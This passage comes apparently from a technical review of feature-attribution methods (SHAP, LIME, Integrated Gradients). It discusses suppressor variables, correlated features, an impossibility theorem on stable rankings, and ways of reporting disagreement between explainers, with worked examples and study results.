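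Explainers can also agree on a feature that has no relationship with the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a class z, equal to 1 or −1, and two features:

x₁ = z + noise, x₂ = the same noise

Suppose x₁ is the class z plus noise, and x₂ is the same noise. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the class perfectly, although x₂, called a suppressor variable, contains no information about the class on its own. If z = 1 and the noise is 0.5, the input is (1.5, 0.5). With a baseline of zero, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give scores of 1.5 and −0.5, and LIME's slopes are 1 and −1. All three methods give x₂ a non-zero score, so an intersection would keep it.

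The usual tests don't reveal a problem either. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 1.5, so a deletion test supports the scores. The scores also add up to the output, but Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to ensure this pass the check trivially.

Whether this is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. The model does use x₂ and would predict worse without it. But *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that people use attributions to check models against expert knowledge, make discoveries and choose interventions, and that all these uses require features associated with the outcome. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. A model may still need age to correct for the normal rise in blood pressure as people get older. A doctor who saw a high score for age could wrongly conclude that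 age was related to the disease.

Combining explainers can't fix this if they all use only the model's function. Wilming and colleagues show that scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output gives x₂ a score of zero. This method works here because it also uses the relationships in the data.

### Two features with the same information

Near-copies cause a different problem, because explainers can divide the credit between them in many ways. Suppose a lending model uses monthly pay, annual pay, debts and age. For one applicant, pay contributes 1.0 in total, debts 0.60 and age 0.55. Two explainers that fit sparse regressions to real applicants might each credit a different measure of pay, while another explainer splits the credit equally:

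| | Monthly pay | Annual pay | Debts | Age | Top-2 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Monthly pay, debts |
| Explainer 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Annual pay, debts |
| Explainer 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Debts, age |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | Debts, age |

The intersection and the majority vote contain only debts, and the top two features by mean score are debts and age. All three strategies omit pay, which influences the prediction most. The union includes pay but lists it twice, along with everything else.

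When two collinear features both relate to the outcome, their SHAP scores depend on how the model uses them. If the model relies on only one, only that one gets a high score, but two near-copies on the same scale get nearly equal scores in a linear model that weights them equally. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity* (2024) is therefore too general in stating that only one of the two features gets a high score.

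A simple remedy is to add up the scores of near-copies before ranking. Pay then scores 1.0 with every explainer, and they all choose pay and debts. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* provides some evidence for grouping. In a synthetic test with three blocks of correlated features, SHAP ranked the blocks correctly once the scores within each block were averaged. However, a group score hides which copy the model uses, which matters if one of them contains mistakes.

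### Why no ranking can satisfy every model

Retraining a model can also shift its reliance from one near-copy to the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that this limits what any ranking can do. The theorem concerns rankings of a whole model's features, for instance by mean absolute SHAP score, and uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher.
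- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model.
- A ranking is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model gives j a higher score than k and another gives k a higher score than j. The paper calls this the Rashomon property. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it places one of the two features higher, say j, and because it is stable, it does so for every model. But one of the models gives k the higher score, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model and therefore can't have all three properties.

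The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the Rashomon property. The paper justifies this property using features that are interchangeable in the data. Swapping their roles in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the scores swapped. If two features are correlated but one is measured more precisely, all good models may rank that one higher, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to the pair. Unstable attributions still seem common in practice, since the paper found them in 68% of 77 public datasets.

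The paper's solution is to give up completeness and report ties. Its method, DASH, trains many models and averages their absolute SHAP scores. A separate test flags pairs whose average gap is small compared with its variation between models. If Δ is the true gap between two features and σ is its standard deviation across models, the number of models needed is

M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²

The constant is 1.645 squared, which corresponds to a 5% chance of getting the order wrong if the average gap is normally distributed. When σ is twice Δ, the analyst needs 11 models. As Δ approaches zero, the number of models needed grows without limit, so a tie is the only sensible answer for interchangeable features. With few models, however, features may appear tied only because the test couldn't detect a real difference.

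Part of the argument also applies to several explainers on one model. If SHAP ranks j above k and LIME ranks k above j, no complete ranking can match both, whether or not the features are correlated. But with only one model, stability across models is no longer required, so a complete ranking can be faithful to that model once the analyst has chosen a definition of importance, provided no two features have equal scores.

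Models retrained with different random seeds are draws from the same process, so averaging their scores estimates a definite quantity. Averaging SHAP and LIME scores does not, because the two methods measure different things. Combining explainers also can't make a ranking stable under retraining. If a retrained model relies on annual pay instead of monthly pay, the scores from every faithful explainer will change too.

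### Explaining one model or averaging over several

Models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Across the 20 datasets in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), 76.8% of pairs of models with equivalent predictions differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% shared none of the three.

An average of attributions over several models may describe none of them. If one model uses only monthly pay and another uses only annual pay, the average splits the attribution equally between the two features. This correctly explains a model that averages the two predictions. But if a bank used only one of the models and gave applicants the averaged explanation, it would be citing a feature that played no part in its decision.

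Vascotto and colleagues tested their average over three models on five tabular datasets, with a different explainer for each model. For the nearest-neighbour model, they compared how far the applicant or patient was, on each feature, from similar cases in the two classes. For the forest, they added up, for each feature, a measure of how mixed the classes were at each split that used it. They explained the neural network with DeepLIFT.

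The table gives robustness, measured as before by the average rank correlation between explanations of similar inputs:

| Dataset | Nearest neighbour | Random forest | Neural network | Average of the three scores | Combined explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Bank | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Heloc | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Cancer | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
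| White wine | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

In tests by Vascotto and colleagues, the combined explanation was less robust than the average of its parts on all five datasets, although they write that its robustness acts as an average. The comparison isn't exact, because they tested the combination only on similar inputs for which none of the three models changed its prediction.

They also checked whether explanations tend to be robust where the three models agree on the prediction. The area under the ROC curve for the combined explanation was between 0.50 and 0.61 on four datasets, little better than chance. It reached 0.92 on the cancer data, but the models disagreed on only 4 of those 50 cases, and the random forest's explanation did equally well. Each model had its own explainer, so the study can't separate differences between models from differences between explainers.

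Agreement across models can be misleading as well. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME gave the same top feature for all 27 similarly accurate models of wine quality on essentially every test input. With SHAP, the top features differed in 10% to 12% of comparisons. The paper interprets LIME's result to mean only that it found no divergence, because LIME's simple local models may miss real differences.

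### Reporting disagreement instead of merging it

A merged score hides how much the explainers disagreed. An analyst can instead report the range of scores, or only the conclusions that every explanation supports. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot et al., 2021) reports only the shared conclusions, for groups of models. It places one feature above another only if that feature ranks higher in every sufficiently accurate model, and otherwise leaves the pair unordered.

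Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with five neural networks trained on synthetic data. Features x₁ and x₂ had identical roles in the formula and identical values in the input being explained, so neither should have ranked higher. Four networks ranked x₂ higher, and x₂ also came out ahead in the average SHAP scores (4.65 against 3.90) and the average ranks. The other network had the second-lowest error of the five. Five tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 37.5% of the time. Laberge and colleagues leave x₁ and x₂ unordered but rank both above the other two features.

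The same rule can be applied to explainers. In the eight-feature example, the three explainers agree on the order of 17 of the 28 pairs. There are 16 pairs with one relevant and one irrelevant feature:

| | Ordered correctly | Ordered wrongly | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by plain mean | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Unanimous order | 11 | 0 | 5 |

The unanimous order avoids wrongly ranking E above D but omits four correct comparisons. Adding explainers can leave more pairs unranked, never fewer, and a lender that has to tell an applicant the main reasons for a rejection may not be able to identify them from an incomplete order. If all the explainers make the same error, the unanimous order also contains it.

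*XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool that shows where SHAP and LIME agree and disagree. Based on case studies, it recommends using agreement as a practical indicator of robustness. Xie and Al-Moubayed's results are a reason for caution about this, especially because two of the tool's three explainers are versions of SHAP. *XALIGN* argues more convincingly for showing disagreement, since conflicts may point to interactions, sparse data or unstable behaviour that an analyst should investigate.

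Some disagreements between explainers are just noise. Patel found that, among LIME's top five or more features, converting a continuous feature into ranges changed the ranking no more than rerunning LIME did. A display of disagreement should therefore also show how much each explainer varies between runs.

Users may not know what to do with conflicting explanations. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, participants who saw a disagreement chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered, but gradient × input only 7.0%. In 32% of cases, they preferred the explanation that better matched their intuition, a preference that could hide a model's unexpected behaviour. Only 2 of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts at work suggested using measures such as faithfulness.

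Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, found a benefit from showing people disagreement between models, rather than between explainers. They asked 178 people to identify fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was wrong on 8 of 20 reviews. Some participants saw only an explanation supporting the model's prediction. Others also saw a second model's opposite prediction and its explanation. The second group followed the first model's wrong predictions significantly less often, but they also trusted that model less, and their overall accuracy was not significantly different.

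If accuracy was unchanged, participants must also have rejected more correct predictions. The study had no group that saw the second model's prediction without its explanation, so the opposing prediction alone may have made people more cautious. With two explainers of the same model, people would not see an opposing prediction, because both explain the same one.
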